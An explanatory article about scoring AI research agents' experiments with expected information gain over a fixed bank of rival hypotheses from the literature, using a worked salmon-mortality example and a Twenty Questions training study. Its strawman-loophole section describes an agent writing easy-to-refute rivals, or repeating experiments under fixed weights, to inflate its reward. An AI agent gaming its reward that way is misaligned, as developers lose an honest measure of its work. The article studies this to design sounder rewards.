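# Stale hypothesis banks: scoring an AI research agent's experiments when its leading hypothesis is not in the published literature

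## What is a hypothesis bank, and why score an AI research agent against one?

An AI research agent is a system built on a language model that proposes hypotheses, chooses experiments to test them and interprets the results. Its developers can reward it for experiments that would distinguish its preferred explanation from competing ones, but they need a list of competitors to do so. One way to supply the list is a hypothesis bank, a set of explanations that the developers take from published work and fix before they score the agent. If the agent's explanation is new, the bank may be stale, meaning that it contains no serious competitor to that explanation. The developers can then end up rewarding experiments that have little to do with the question.

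Agents of this type work in a loop. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) formally defines one version, in which the agent at each step either proposes or revises a hypothesis, or runs an experiment and reads the outcome. It stops when it submits a final hypothesis or uses up its budget of experiments. In one of the paper's test environments, the agent has to recover a hidden, altered law of gravitation. It sets the masses of two bodies and the distance between them, and receives the force. At any moment the agent favours one explanation, its leading hypothesis. A rival is another explanation of the same facts that predicts a different result in at least one possible experiment.

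The revising step goes wrong fairly often. Yu and colleagues sorted the failures of an agent running on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a small Google model. In about a quarter of the failures on each of two benchmarks, the agent recognised conflicting evidence but kept its belief. On the chemistry benchmark, the most common failure was limiting the search to too few hypotheses. One small model is weak evidence about agents in general, but a reward for testing rival hypotheses is meant to correct these habits.

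Developers can use a reward to train a model or to select among its outputs. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) describes this kind of training on simulated laboratory tasks. The agent receives a claimed treatment effect, the smallest difference that matters, the laboratory's own data with a quality-control log, and a budget for buying new experiments. A verifier checks the decisions the agent commits to. Selection leaves the model unchanged. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes how Google's Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses in a tournament, with a model choosing the better of two. A flawed score does harm in both uses, but probably more in training, where many attempts give the agent many chances to find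 behaviour that the program scores too highly.

When someone knows the correct answer, as the builder of a simulator does, the simplest way to score a research agent is to grade its final answer. Nobody knows the answer to an open research question, so a developer who wants to reward an agent for working on one has to judge its experiments instead.

### Discriminating experiments and expected information gain

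Suppose a desk lamp goes dark, and either the bulb has burned out or the circuit breaker has tripped. Flicking the lamp's switch again is an experiment that cannot favour either hypothesis, because both predict that the lamp will stay dark. Plugging a radio into the same socket is a better experiment because it discriminates between the two hypotheses. The radio will play if the bulb has burned out and stay silent if the breaker has tripped.

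Expected information gain turns this into a number. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about which hypothesis is true that an experiment is expected to bring. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If p(h) is the probability of hypothesis h, then

H[p(h)] = −Σ p(h) log₂ p(h),

where the sum runs over the listed hypotheses. Entropy is zero when one hypothesis has all the probability and one bit when two are equally likely. For a proposed experiment x with possible results y,

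EIG(x) = H[p(h)] − Σ p(y | x) · H[p(h | x, y)],

where this sum runs over the possible results. The first term is the uncertainty before the experiment. The second is the uncertainty that would remain after each result, averaged according to how probable each result is.

If the two lamp hypotheses are equally likely, the expected information gain is zero bits from the switch and one bit from the radio. Now suppose the radio fails to play one time in five even with power. Music has a probability of 0.4 and still shows that the bulb is at fault. Silence has a probability of 0.6 and leaves a one-in-six chance that the bulb is at fault, which is 0.65 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.39 bits, and the radio's expected information gain falls to 0.61 bits.

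The formula comes from Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics that chooses experiments by their expected value under an explicit probability model. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits it to Dennis Lindley's 1956 work. According to *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024), criteria of this kind were largely infeasible to compute for decades. Lindley's measure applies to any unknown quantity, and its use for telling rival models apart goes back to George Box and William Hill in 1967. *Optimal Bayesian Design for Model Discrimination via Classification* (Hainy, Price and colleagues, 2019) calls it the most popular criterion for that purpose and states its underlying assumption that one of K candidate models is true.

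That assumption matters because every quantity in the formula comes from the list. Even p(y | x), the probability of a result, is an average over the predictions of the listed hypotheses. An explanation missing from the list contributes nothing, however plausible it is. In *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) note that, in general, the method works only as well as the assumed model matches the process that generates the data. They acknowledge that rules of thumb can do better when nobody can build an accurate model.

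Discrimination credit rewards an experiment in proportion to how well its result separates the hypotheses in a scored set, which the developer chooses. Expected information gain is the natural way to compute it. This measure rewards any reduction of uncertainty within the set, including uncertainty between two rivals that the agent does not favour.

Language models can already use the measure to choose experiments well. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, trained an open-weight model to state calibrated probabilities for biological hypotheses, such as that a given drug lowers the activity of a given gene in a given cell line. When they used it to pick the next experiment, it gained about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best frontier model they prompted. However, each of their episodes concerns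 a single hypothesis that the data either support or do not. "Not supported" is not an explanation, so the task never requires the model to distinguish between competing explanations. Discrimination credit does require this, so someone has to write the competing explanations.

### The strawman loophole

An agent that writes its own rival hypotheses can choose ones that are easy to rule out. For example, an agent that favours the burned-out bulb could list theft of the lamp as the only rival, look at the desk, and get credit for a decisive observation. Sensible probabilities would limit that credit, since a rival with a probability of 1 per cent leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty to remove. But if the scorer weights all listed hypotheses equally, or takes the weights from the agent, the agent can earn the full bit. How readily a research agent would learn this trick in training seems to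 be an open question.

Several published systems let the agent's own models write the alternatives. In *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), a small language model produces batches of candidate hypotheses, a larger one turns them into a primary hypothesis with alternatives, and the system runs experiments for which the hypotheses predict different results. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) prompts an agent working alone to attack its hypothesis with "the strongest alternative you can construct". When disagreement between predictions is used only to choose the next experiment, a weak alternative wastes budget and doesn't benefit the agent. Rewarding the agent for disagreement gives it an incentive to write weak alternatives, even if it is instructed to write strong ones.

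With a hypothesis bank, the agent doesn't choose the rivals to its leading hypothesis. The developers collect explanations from the literature, fix the list, and compute discrimination credit over the leading hypothesis and the bank's entries. Researchers proposed those explanations for their own reasons, not to give the agent something easy to rule out. Some entries can still be weak, because the literature includes explanations that later experiments refuted. If the scorer gives a refuted explanation the same weight as a current one, the agent can again earn credit for ruling out a strawman, so the weights have to reflect the existing evidence.

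### How developers would build a bank, and what it would cost

Building a hypothesis bank takes four steps: retrieving papers, extracting their explanations, merging duplicates, and attaching predictions to each entry. Published systems perform versions of each step, usually for other purposes.

Retrieval at scale looks feasible. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) used 13,700 papers to synthesise 2,900 theories. These matched existing evidence better than theories a language model wrote from memory, and they better predicted the results of 4,600 papers written afterwards. This is some reason to prefer the literature to a model's memory of it. A hypothesis bank is narrower, though, because it needs competing explanations of the same facts, whereas these theories consist of general laws.

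*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) prints a working prompt for extracting hypotheses from papers. The prompt limits the model to hypotheses that a paper's authors state explicitly and place at the core of their argument. It excludes background facts and vague statements of promise, and forbids the model to infer hypotheses of its own. The ban on inference is useful for a bank because it keeps out rival hypotheses that the model generates. But the restriction to core hypotheses would exclude competing explanations that a bank needs, since authors often mention these in a paragraph near the end in order to dismiss them.

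Duplicate entries are hard to merge because their wording is an unreliable guide. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of mechanisms from papers in 14 fields, warns that wording alone is not enough to score hypotheses in open form. Two entries can share most of their words and predict opposite results, or share none and always predict the same result. For discrimination credit, entries that make the same predictions for every available experiment should count as one rival. Missing such duplicates distorts the score. Suppose a bank has four equally weighted entries, and three state the same explanation in different words. That explanation starts with three quarters of the probability. The bank starts with two bits of uncertainty, but no experiment can remove more than 0.81 bits on average, because none can distinguish between the three duplicates.

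The fourth step probably takes the most work. To calculate expected information gain, the scorer needs the probability of each possible result under every entry, for any experiment the agent might propose. Most papers give a paragraph of prose instead of these probabilities. If a field writes its explanations as equations, a program can simulate them. Otherwise, a language model would have to estimate the probabilities. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on information gain over a fixed list in the guessing game Twenty Questions, and used a separate, larger model to supply the likelihoods. In a scientific bank, an error at this step becomes an error in the reward. If the scorer wrongly predicts different results under two entries, the agent earns credit for an experiment that doesn't distinguish them.

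Using a hypothesis bank also takes computation. Hainy and colleagues point out that searching for an optimal design can require calculating many thousands of model probabilities, which is why earlier work on model discrimination kept to fairly simple models. A fixed bank omits explanations published after its closing date and those that nobody has published.

### Another use of the term

In some systems, "hypothesis bank" instead means a running record of what the agent has already tested. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) describes ExperiGen, a system in which one agent proposes hypotheses and another tests them statistically. Those that pass enter a "hypothesis bank", which the first agent reads before proposing more. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (Koo,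 Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes a "hypothesis memory bank" of ideas about neural network design. Each idea starts with a confidence of 0.5, which rises or falls with the experiments, and the bank also stores a count of tests and notes on failures. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a similar record, without using the name, as a log that the agent can add to but not delete from.

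These records are the agent's memory, which it writes as the research proceeds and uses to avoid repeating itself. A bank of rivals comes from outside the agent, stays fixed during scoring, and is used for comparison with the leading hypothesis. The entries in the agent's record also need not compete with each other. ExperiGen's running example is the question of what makes a counterargument persuasive, and its bank could hold both "longer arguments persuade" and "arguments with citations persuade", since both may be true. Computing discrimination credit over such a record would also reopen the strawman loophole, because the agent wrote the entries.

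### Published systems and the missing combination

Rewarding a system for useful experiments is established practice, at least in simulated worlds. *WorldLLM* (2025) reports using reinforcement learning to train agents to collect observations that help a language model refine its hypotheses. Choosing experiments to separate candidate explanations is also established. *ATLAS* (2026) tries to work out how a simulated learner makes its choices. It starts with models that it generates or a user supplies, then designs experiments to maximise the disagreement between them. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) gets candidate models from a language model and chooses experiments for the value of their information.

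*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) presents the closest precedent for scoring against a published list, a chemistry benchmark whose 20 candidates are mechanisms of catalytic reactions that Burés and Larrosa described in 2023. In each of 200 simulated reaction systems, one of the 20 is true, and the agent has five rounds to find out which. The agent sets the starting concentrations of substrate, product and catalyst, and the simulator returns noisy measurements and a score for how well each mechanism fits all the data so far. Kuroki and colleagues track both accuracy and the entropy over the 20 candidates, to see how much uncertainty the chosen experiments remove.

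Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the ten models tested, beat both an evenly spread set of experiments and a standard adaptive search. A procedure that simulated every mechanism and chose experiments by approximate expected information gain did better still. Weaker models could often identify which mechanisms remained plausible and how they differed, but were less reliable at using that knowledge to design experiments and make sharp predictions. The finding about experiments is less certain because it relies on scores from language-model judges, with which human experts agreed only inconsistently. If it holds, designing such experiments is a skill that models might learn from discrimination credit.

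Kuroki and colleagues use their list only to evaluate agents, not to train them. No published system appears to train a scientific agent on a bank of rival hypotheses from the literature, though this is hard to confirm because new preprints appear every week. Training an agent this way is therefore a proposal, as are merging entries by their predictions and using a bank on open research questions. In the chemistry benchmark, the list always contains the true mechanism because the builders chose the mechanism from it, whereas a bank for an open research question may not contain the true hypothesis.

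## What goes wrong when the agent's leading hypothesis is new?

A hypothesis bank can work without containing the true explanation, but it needs at least one live rival to the agent's leading hypothesis, so that the agent earns credit for an experiment that could prove that hypothesis wrong. A rival is live if it fits the existing evidence about as well as the leading hypothesis, meaning that the evidence favours the leading hypothesis by no more than a factor the developer states in advance, such as ten. A bank is stale if it has no live rival, although one exists or someone could write one.

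This problem is especially likely with new hypotheses, because nobody has had a reason to publish a rival to an explanation that nobody has proposed. A worked example, set in an investigation into salmon deaths near Seattle, shows how this affects discrimination credit. The deaths, the investigation and the laboratory findings are real, but the AI research agent, its bank and all the probabilities are fictional.

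### Why coho salmon died in Seattle's streams

In the 1990s, Seattle and neighbouring cities restored several streams, partly to see whether salmon would return. Coho salmon returned, but many swam erratically at the surface and died within hours, before spawning. *Recurrent Die-Offs of Adult Coho Salmon Returning to Spawn in Puget Sound* (Scholz, Myers and colleagues, 2011) reports daily surveys of one urban creek from 2002 to 2009. Between 60 and 100 per cent of each autumn's run died early, compared with less than 1 per cent in a forested creek. Disease, pesticides, water temperature and oxygen showed no relationship to the deaths. The fish showed signs of exposure to metals and petroleum hydrocarbons, both of which come from motor vehicles, and the researchers suspected a contaminant in urban runoff that nobody had yet identified.

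Spromberg, Baldwin and colleagues (2015), in *Coho salmon spawner mortality in western US urban watersheds*, tested the two main suspected causes, metals and hydrocarbons. They exposed healthy adult coho to artificial storm water, made by adding both to clean well water at or above the concentrations found in urban runoff. These mixtures did not cause the fatal symptoms, but real runoff from a busy Seattle road, collected during nine storms, killed all the exposed fish.

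A larger team found the cause five years later, according to *CUW Research Identifies Salmon Killer* (University of Washington Tacoma, 2020). Water containing chemicals from tyre particles was highly toxic to salmon, so the researchers removed one group of chemicals after another, testing what remained on fish, until one unknown substance dominated the mixture. They knew its chemical formula but could not match it to anything. Then Zhenyu Tian, the lead author, realised that it might not be a chemical that manufacturers add to tyres, "but something related". It was 6PPD-quinone, which forms when the tyre preservative 6PPD reacts with ozone in the air. *Roadway Runoff Induced Acute Mortality in Juvenile Coho Salmon During Spring Storm* (Brown, Ivy and colleagues, 2026) still names it as the primary cause.

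Suppose an AI research agent is working on the problem shortly before that discovery. It knows that tyre chemicals are lethal, and its leading hypothesis, L, is that 6PPD itself kills the fish. The developers drew its hypothesis bank from papers published up to the end of 2015. The bank has two entries, metals (B1) and petroleum hydrocarbons (B2). The missing rival, R, is that 6PPD is harmless at these concentrations and a product of its reaction with ozone kills the fish.

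The agent is considering two experiments. In experiment 1, it soaks particles of worn tyre in water, removes the metals and hydrocarbons, and exposes coho to what is left. In experiment 2, it adds metals, hydrocarbons and pure 6PPD to clean water, keeps ozone out, and exposes coho to that. In both, "yes" means the fish die.

| Hypothesis | Place in the example | Probability of "yes" in experiment 1 | Probability of "yes" in experiment 2 |
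|---|---|---|---|
| L: 6PPD | Leading hypothesis, new | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B1: metals | Bank entry | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B2: petroleum hydrocarbons | Bank entry | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| R: ozone product of 6PPD | Missing from the bank | 0.9 | 0.1 |

No probability is 0 or 1, because experiments go wrong. The purification might remove the poison by accident, or a little ozone might leak in.

The evidence so far cannot distinguish L from R, since worn tyres supply both 6PPD and its ozone product, but it counts heavily against metals and hydrocarbons. Someone who knew of all four hypotheses might therefore give L and R a probability of 0.49 each, and B1 and B2 0.01 each. Two independent results can be enough to produce odds of 49 to 1 against a bank entry. If each result has a probability of 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.1 under another, it multiplies the odds between them by nine, so two such results take even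 odds to 81 to 1.

### The credit for each experiment

There is a shortcut for calculating expected information gain here. Rainforth and colleagues point out that the measure is symmetrical: the amount an experiment's result is expected to reveal about the hypotheses equals the amount that knowing the true hypothesis would reveal about the result. So one can start with the uncertainty about whether the fish will die and subtract the uncertainty that would remain if one knew the true hypothesis. Every hypothesis in the table gives "yes" a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty in both cases. Therefore

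EIG(x) = h(p(yes)) − 0.469,

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no result.

Suppose the developers give half the scoring weight to the leading hypothesis and divide the other half equally between the bank entries, so that L has 0.5, B1 has 0.25 and B2 has 0.25. The credit is then:

- Experiment 1: p(yes) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.5. The entropy of the result is 1 bit, and the credit is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.
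- Experiment 2: p(yes) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.9. The entropy is 0.469 bits, and the credit is 0.469 − 0.469 = 0 bits.

Repeating the calculation with the beliefs of someone who knows about R gives the value that the experiments really have at this stage of the research:

- Experiment 1: p(yes) = 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.884. The entropy is 0.518 bits, and the value is 0.049 bits.
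- Experiment 2: p(yes) = 0.51 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.1 = 0.508. The entropy is just under 1 bit, and the value is 0.531 bits.

The reward ranks the two experiments in the wrong order. The agent receives about ten times the reward that experiment 1 deserves and nothing for experiment 2, although only experiment 2 could refute its leading hypothesis in favour of the explanation that turned out to be right. The bank was supposed to keep out strawman rivals, but later evidence has made strawmen of metals and hydrocarbons, which were serious explanations when researchers proposed them.

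The reversal holds even if R is less plausible than L. Experiment 1 separates the two bank entries, which together have a probability of 0.02, from everything else. Experiment 2 separates R from everything else with the same amount of noise, so if the bank entries keep their 0.02, experiment 2 is worth more once R's probability exceeds 0.02. If R had a probability of only 0.1, experiment 2 would still be worth 0.21 bits, more than four times as much as experiment 1.

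The reversal also occurs when uncertainty is measured not in bits but by a simpler criterion that Hainy and colleagues discuss, the chance of picking the wrong hypothesis after seeing the result. With the scoring weights above, experiment 1 lowers that chance from 50 to 32.5 per cent, and experiment 2 leaves it at 50. With R included, experiment 1 leaves it at 51 per cent, whereas experiment 2 lowers it to about 12. A developer who switched to this criterion would still reward the wrong experiment.

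### Misspecified models in experimental design

Statisticians study a closely related problem called model misspecification. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) defines a model as misspecified if no setting of its parameters can reproduce the true relationship, and warns that beliefs updated with such a model become unreliable or biased. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes how, under misspecification, expected information gain can favour experiments that look highly informative under the assumed model but do not provide that information when the data come from the true process.

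A faulty model causes more trouble in choosing experiments than in ordinary data analysis because, as Rainforth and colleagues explain, the experimenter uses it both to interpret the data and to decide which data to collect. They describe occasional catastrophic failures in which the procedure gets stuck on similar experiments. In an extreme example, the experimenter wants to learn the slope and intercept of a straight line, and the measure always favours observations at the ends of the available range. This is efficient if the relationship is a straight line, but if it is a curve, the experimenter never collects the observations in the middle that would reveal the curve.

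If 6PPD itself had been the poison in the salmon example, the scored set would have contained the true hypothesis, and Hainy and colleagues' assumption that one of the candidates is true would have held. Experiment 2 would still have been worth 0.53 bits, because nobody could yet have ruled out the ozone product, but the agent would still have received no reward for it. So a stale bank distorts the reward whenever a serious possibility is missing, whether or not that possibility turns out to be true.

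*Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes a measure of this kind of damage. Its "expected generalized information gain" is the information gained or lost, with respect to a true model, when the experimenter uses a faulty model to design the experiment. The comparison between credit and value in the salmon example serves a similar purpose, but it uses a fuller list of hypotheses instead of a known truth. Developers can make either comparison in a simulation, where they know what they left out. On an open research question, they would first have to find the missing rival.

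### Three ways to compute the reward

Developers could compute discrimination credit in at least three ways: with fixed weights, with weights updated on the evidence, or over the bank entries alone. None of these three gives the agent credit for experiment 2.

The simplest option is to fix the weights, so the scorer gives L 0.5 and each bank entry 0.25 at every step, whatever the experiments have shown. The agent can then run experiment 1, see the fish die, and run it again for another 0.53 bits. Three runs score 1.59 bits and ten score 5.3, although the scored set contains only 1.5 bits of uncertainty. Since experiment 1 cannot distinguish metals from hydrocarbons, repeating it could never remove more than 1 bit of that uncertainty. Fixed weights would allow this even with a good bank, but with a stale one the agent has no higher-scoring experiment to run instead of refuting rivals that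 are already ruled out.

The scorer can prevent most of this excess reward by updating the weights with Bayes' rule after each result. If it starts from the evidence in the example but leaves out R, L has a weight of 0.961 and the two bank entries have about 0.02 each. Experiment 1 then earns 0.092 bits. If the fish die, a second run earns 0.011 bits and a third about 0.001. But experiment 2 still earns nothing, and soon the agent can earn almost nothing for any experiment on the question, so the question would look settled to a developer watching the rewards.

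The updated weights also make the agent look far too sure of itself. After one more "yes" in experiment 1, the weight on 6PPD rises to 99.5 per cent, and after two it reaches 99.95 per cent. If R were on the list, the probability of 6PPD would stay close to 50 per cent, because the ozone product predicts the same deaths. Suppose the agent runs experiment 2 despite the lack of credit, and the fish survive. Someone who knew of R would cut the probability of 6PPD from 49 to 10 per cent and raise that of the ozone product to 90. The scorer would not change its weights at all, because L, B1 and B2 all gave survival the same probability, 0.1.

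The third way is to leave L out of the scored set and reward the agent for distinguishing between the bank entries. A developer might choose this because the agent supplies its own hypothesis's predictions and could adjust them to make an experiment look decisive. With only metals and hydrocarbons in the set, at 0.5 each, experiments 1 and 2 earn nothing because the two entries make the same prediction in each. To earn credit, the agent needs something like experiment 3, which adds metals alone to clean water. The metals hypothesis gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, and the other hypotheses give it 0.1. This experiment earns 0.53 bits, but it is worth only about 0.02 bits with R included. Spromberg and colleagues had already run a metals-only exposure in 2012, so the agent would earn its highest reward for distinguishing between two explanations that the evidence had ruled out.

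Updating the weights does not solve this problem at first. When the scorer removes every other hypothesis and rescales the weights to add up to 1, two dead rivals at 0.01 each rise to 0.5 each. The credit would fall only if further evidence favoured one dead rival over the other.

| How the scorer weights the hypotheses | Experiment 1: tyre chemicals without metals or hydrocarbons | Experiment 2: metals, hydrocarbons and 6PPD without ozone | Experiment 3: metals alone |
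|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights on L, B1 and B2 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Updated weights on L, B1 and B2 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B1 and B2 only | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Value with R included | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.02 |

All figures in the table are in bits. The zeros for experiment 2 hold for any division of weight among L, B1 and B2, because all three predict death with a probability of 0.9 and the result therefore cannot distinguish between them.

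Updated weights are the best of the three because they limit how much the agent can earn from discredited rivals. They would still be needed if the developers later found R and added it to the bank. With fixed weights of 0.5 on L and the other half divided equally among the three rivals, experiment 1 would earn 0.48 bits and experiment 2 would earn 0.31. That order is still wrong, because the scorer would be giving metals and hydrocarbons as much weight as the ozone product. Experiment 2 comes first only when the weights are updated and the list is complete.

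A more cautious calculation that allows for a faulty list could lower some of the wrong rewards without anyone having to find R, but it would not produce the right one. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* treats the choice of experiment as a game in which the experimenter picks a way of choosing experiments, and nature then picks the least favourable data-generating process within a fixed distance of the assumed model. Without that limit, nature could make every result independent of the quantity of interest, which would reduce the information gain from any experiment to zero. A worst-case calculation of this kind could reduce the credit for experiment 1. It could not raise the credit for experiment 2, which is zero under the assumed model, because the worst case cannot be better than the assumed one.

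Nobody appears to have tested how much harm these rewards would do in training, and the table shows only what a scorer would award. An agent might choose experiment 2 anyway if its developers also rewarded it for something else, such as accurate predictions. But the small rewards under updated weights may matter more than they seem to, because some reinforcement-learning methods rescale rewards across a group of attempts at the same task. After rescaling, a consistent difference of 0.09 bits can influence the agent as strongly as one of 0.53.

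### Novelty and staleness

Whether the agent's hypothesis has been published and whether the bank contains a live rival are separate questions, and the salmon investigation includes a case of each combination of answers. Developers therefore cannot tell whether a bank is stale just by checking whether the hypothesis appears in the literature.

| | The bank has a live rival | The bank has no live rival |
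|---|---|---|
| **The leading hypothesis is new** | 2011: an unnamed tyre chemical, with metals and hydrocarbons in the bank | 2019: 6PPD, with metals and hydrocarbons in the bank |
| **The leading hypothesis is published** | 2011: metals, with hydrocarbons in the bank | 2026: 6PPD-quinone, with metals and hydrocarbons in the bank |

In 2011, metals and hydrocarbons were both still plausible explanations. Scholz and colleagues had found signs of both in the fish, and nobody had yet published results from the artificial storm water tests. If an agent had proposed then that a tyre chemical was responsible, its hypothesis would have been new and the bank would have worked well. Experiment 1 would have been an excellent choice because it would have tested the new hypothesis against the explanations it was meant to replace. Many new hypotheses are in this position, because researchers usually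 propose them as alternatives to an accepted explanation that remains plausible until the evidence rules it out.

The same two entries were no longer live in 2019, because Spromberg and colleagues had published their results since 2011. The bank had not changed, and the agent's hypothesis was no newer than it would have been in 2011. An agent's own experiments could cause the same change. Suppose it starts with a tyre hypothesis, two equally plausible bank entries and a stated factor of ten. It runs experiment 1 and the fish die, which makes the odds against each entry 9 to 1, so both are still live. It repeats the experiment with the same result, and the odds become 81 to 1. If someone could write a live rival such as R, the good experiments that the bank encouraged have now made it stale.

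That condition matters most for the published hypothesis in the bottom right of the table. Tian (2021), in *A ubiquitous tire rubber-derived chemical induces acute mortality in coho salmon*, reported 6PPD-quinone at toxic concentrations in runoff and affected creeks along the US West Coast. Brown and colleagues exposed young coho to water from one creek during three spring storms, and about 80 per cent died, while none of those in groundwater did. An agent that took 6PPD-quinone as its leading hypothesis today would find no viable rival in a bank of metals and hydrocarbons. If nobody could write a viable rival either, the evidence would have settled the question, so the bank would not be stale and the low credit under updated weights would be correct.

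Other published explanations have no live rival in the literature because nobody has seriously tried to challenge them. The bank is stale for these explanations even if they are decades old, and developers who searched for matching papers would miss the problem because they would find plenty. A developer who judged staleness by novelty would therefore give up a useful bank in the 2011 case and trust an empty one whenever an old explanation had gone unchallenged.

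## What happens in experiments when the scored set leaves out what matters?

The closest experimental evidence comes from Twenty Questions, a game in which a player tries to identify a hidden target by asking up to twenty questions. In October 2026, Kriz and colleagues reported training a small language model to ask better questions by rewarding it for expected information gain over a fixed list of possible targets. In one test, they left a large class of targets off the list, and the trained model did worse than the untrained one on targets from that class.

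The game has the same structure as choosing experiments. As *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* points out, each question is an experiment and each answer is its result. The hypotheses are the possible targets.

### Training on a fixed list of animals

The main list has 200 animals, all equally probable at the start of a game. The model in training is Gemma-4-E4B-it, a small open-weight model from Google. It reads the category and the questions and answers so far, writes out some reasoning, and asks one question. A separate model, GPT-5, then estimates the probability of the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe" for every animal on the list. A program uses these estimates to calculate the question's expected information gain. The model tries eight questions from the same position, and the training method, GRPO, makes those that score above the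 group's average more likely.

After each answer in a game, the scorer updates the animals' probabilities by Bayes' rule, which corresponds to the updated weights that worked best in the salmon example. There is no leading hypothesis, so the scorer rewards any reduction in uncertainty within the list.

Kriz and colleagues used 100 of the 200 animals as hidden targets in training and took the test targets from the rest. The test animals were therefore on the list, but the model had never had to find them. The list also contains duplicates, as a bank from the literature would. Its twelve tigers include the Siberian and the Amur tiger, which are the same animal, and it has separate entries for "honey bee" and "honeybee".

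### Leaving out the non-mammals

In the key test, Kriz and colleagues compared two models, one trained with a list of 100 varied animals and the other with a list of 100 mammals. They told both models that the category was animals.

Every entry on the mammal list gives the same answer to "Is it a mammal?", so the question scores almost zero. Experiment 2 in the salmon example scored zero for the same reason. But "Is it a mammal?" is one of the best first questions for a player who has to find any animal. About 140 of the 200 animals on the main list are mammals, so the question would score about 0.6 nats there, and the maximum for a question with two possible answers is 0.69. (A nat is 1.44 bits.) GRPO probably makes the problem worse, because a question that scores zero becomes less likely whenever the other questions in its group score more.

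| List used for the reward | Information per question on animals | Games solved, animals | Games solved, plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 varied animals | 0.330 nats | 43.3% | 40.7% |
| 100 varied animals | 0.330 nats | 41.3% | 28.0% |
| 100 mammals | 0.245 nats | 16.7% | below 28.0% |

Each solve rate comes from 150 games, so the mammal list reduced the number of animals found from 62 to 25. Each question yields only about a quarter less information, but the loss accumulates over a game. With 200 equally likely animals, a player starts with 5.3 nats of uncertainty. Removing all of it would take about 16 questions at 0.330 nats each, but about 22 at 0.245 nats each, which is more than the game allows.

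A separate comparison used 25 mammals and 25 non-mammals that neither model had trained on. On the non-mammals, the model trained with the mammal list did worse than the untrained model. Surprisingly, it also did worse on the mammals than the model trained with varied animals. Kriz and colleagues suggest that a varied list exposes the model to more kinds of features, some of which also help tell mammals apart.

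It isn't clear how much of the damage came from the reward. Kriz and colleagues restricted both the list and the hidden targets to mammals, so this model never practised on a game with a bird or a fish as the answer. According to their appendix, the targets affect which positions the model practises from, and the list determines which questions earn a reward there. Separating the two effects would require training one model with a mammal list and varied targets, and another with a varied list and mammal targets. The reported error bars cover repeated evaluations of the same trained models, not repeated training runs. Chance in the evaluation is unlikely to explain a gap of 62 games to 25, but some of the gap could be due to chance in training.

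The mammal list also differed from a stale hypothesis bank. Every mammal on it had many live rivals at the start of the game, so the model could earn a reward for many useful questions, whereas an agent with a stale bank would have only discredited rivals to test. The experiment therefore shows that a gap in the scored set can damage what a model learns, but it doesn't show how much damage a stale bank would do.

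### Where training on a fixed list helped

Training with the full list of 200 animals improved the model's questions even on subjects the list did not cover. The trained model solved more games about animals, plants, celebrities and countries than the untrained one. Having the untrained model reason before each question lowered its solve rate in all four categories, so the improvement came from the training and not just from the extra reasoning.

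Kriz and colleagues also compared their model with two methods whose hypotheses come from the language model itself. In BED-LLM, the language model lists candidate answers during the game and looks for a question that separates them. ASIG, the method in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, computes the reward during training from the model's own candidates and predictions. The model trained on the fixed list did better than both on animals, plants and countries, and about as well as the stronger version of ASIG on celebrities. It took 39 seconds a game, compared with nearly 40 minutes for BED-LLM.

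These results give some support for using an external list, but the methods also differed in other ways. The other two did not have GPT-5 to predict the answers, and neither trained the model's reasoning. A bank's advantage over model-generated hypotheses could therefore be smaller than these results suggest.

There is still a good theoretical reason to keep the list outside the model. If the model in training also supplies the hypotheses and their predictions, each update changes both its questions and the standard for judging them. Kriz and colleagues show that the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model, then has two parts. One part improves the questions under the current standard, and the other raises the score by changing the standard. This second part is mathematically related to the strawman loophole, although it can occur without anyone intending it. It disappears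 when the list is fixed.

The experiments also compared rewarding a question's expected information gain with rewarding the information its actual answer provided. The expected version did better on animals, where it raised the solve rate from 34.0 to 43.3 per cent, and on plants and countries, but worse on celebrities. It averages over all the animals and answers that the scorer considers possible, which removes some of the luck from the reward. It also ties the reward more closely to the list, because a question with the same answer for every entry has an expected reward of zero, whatever the real answer is.

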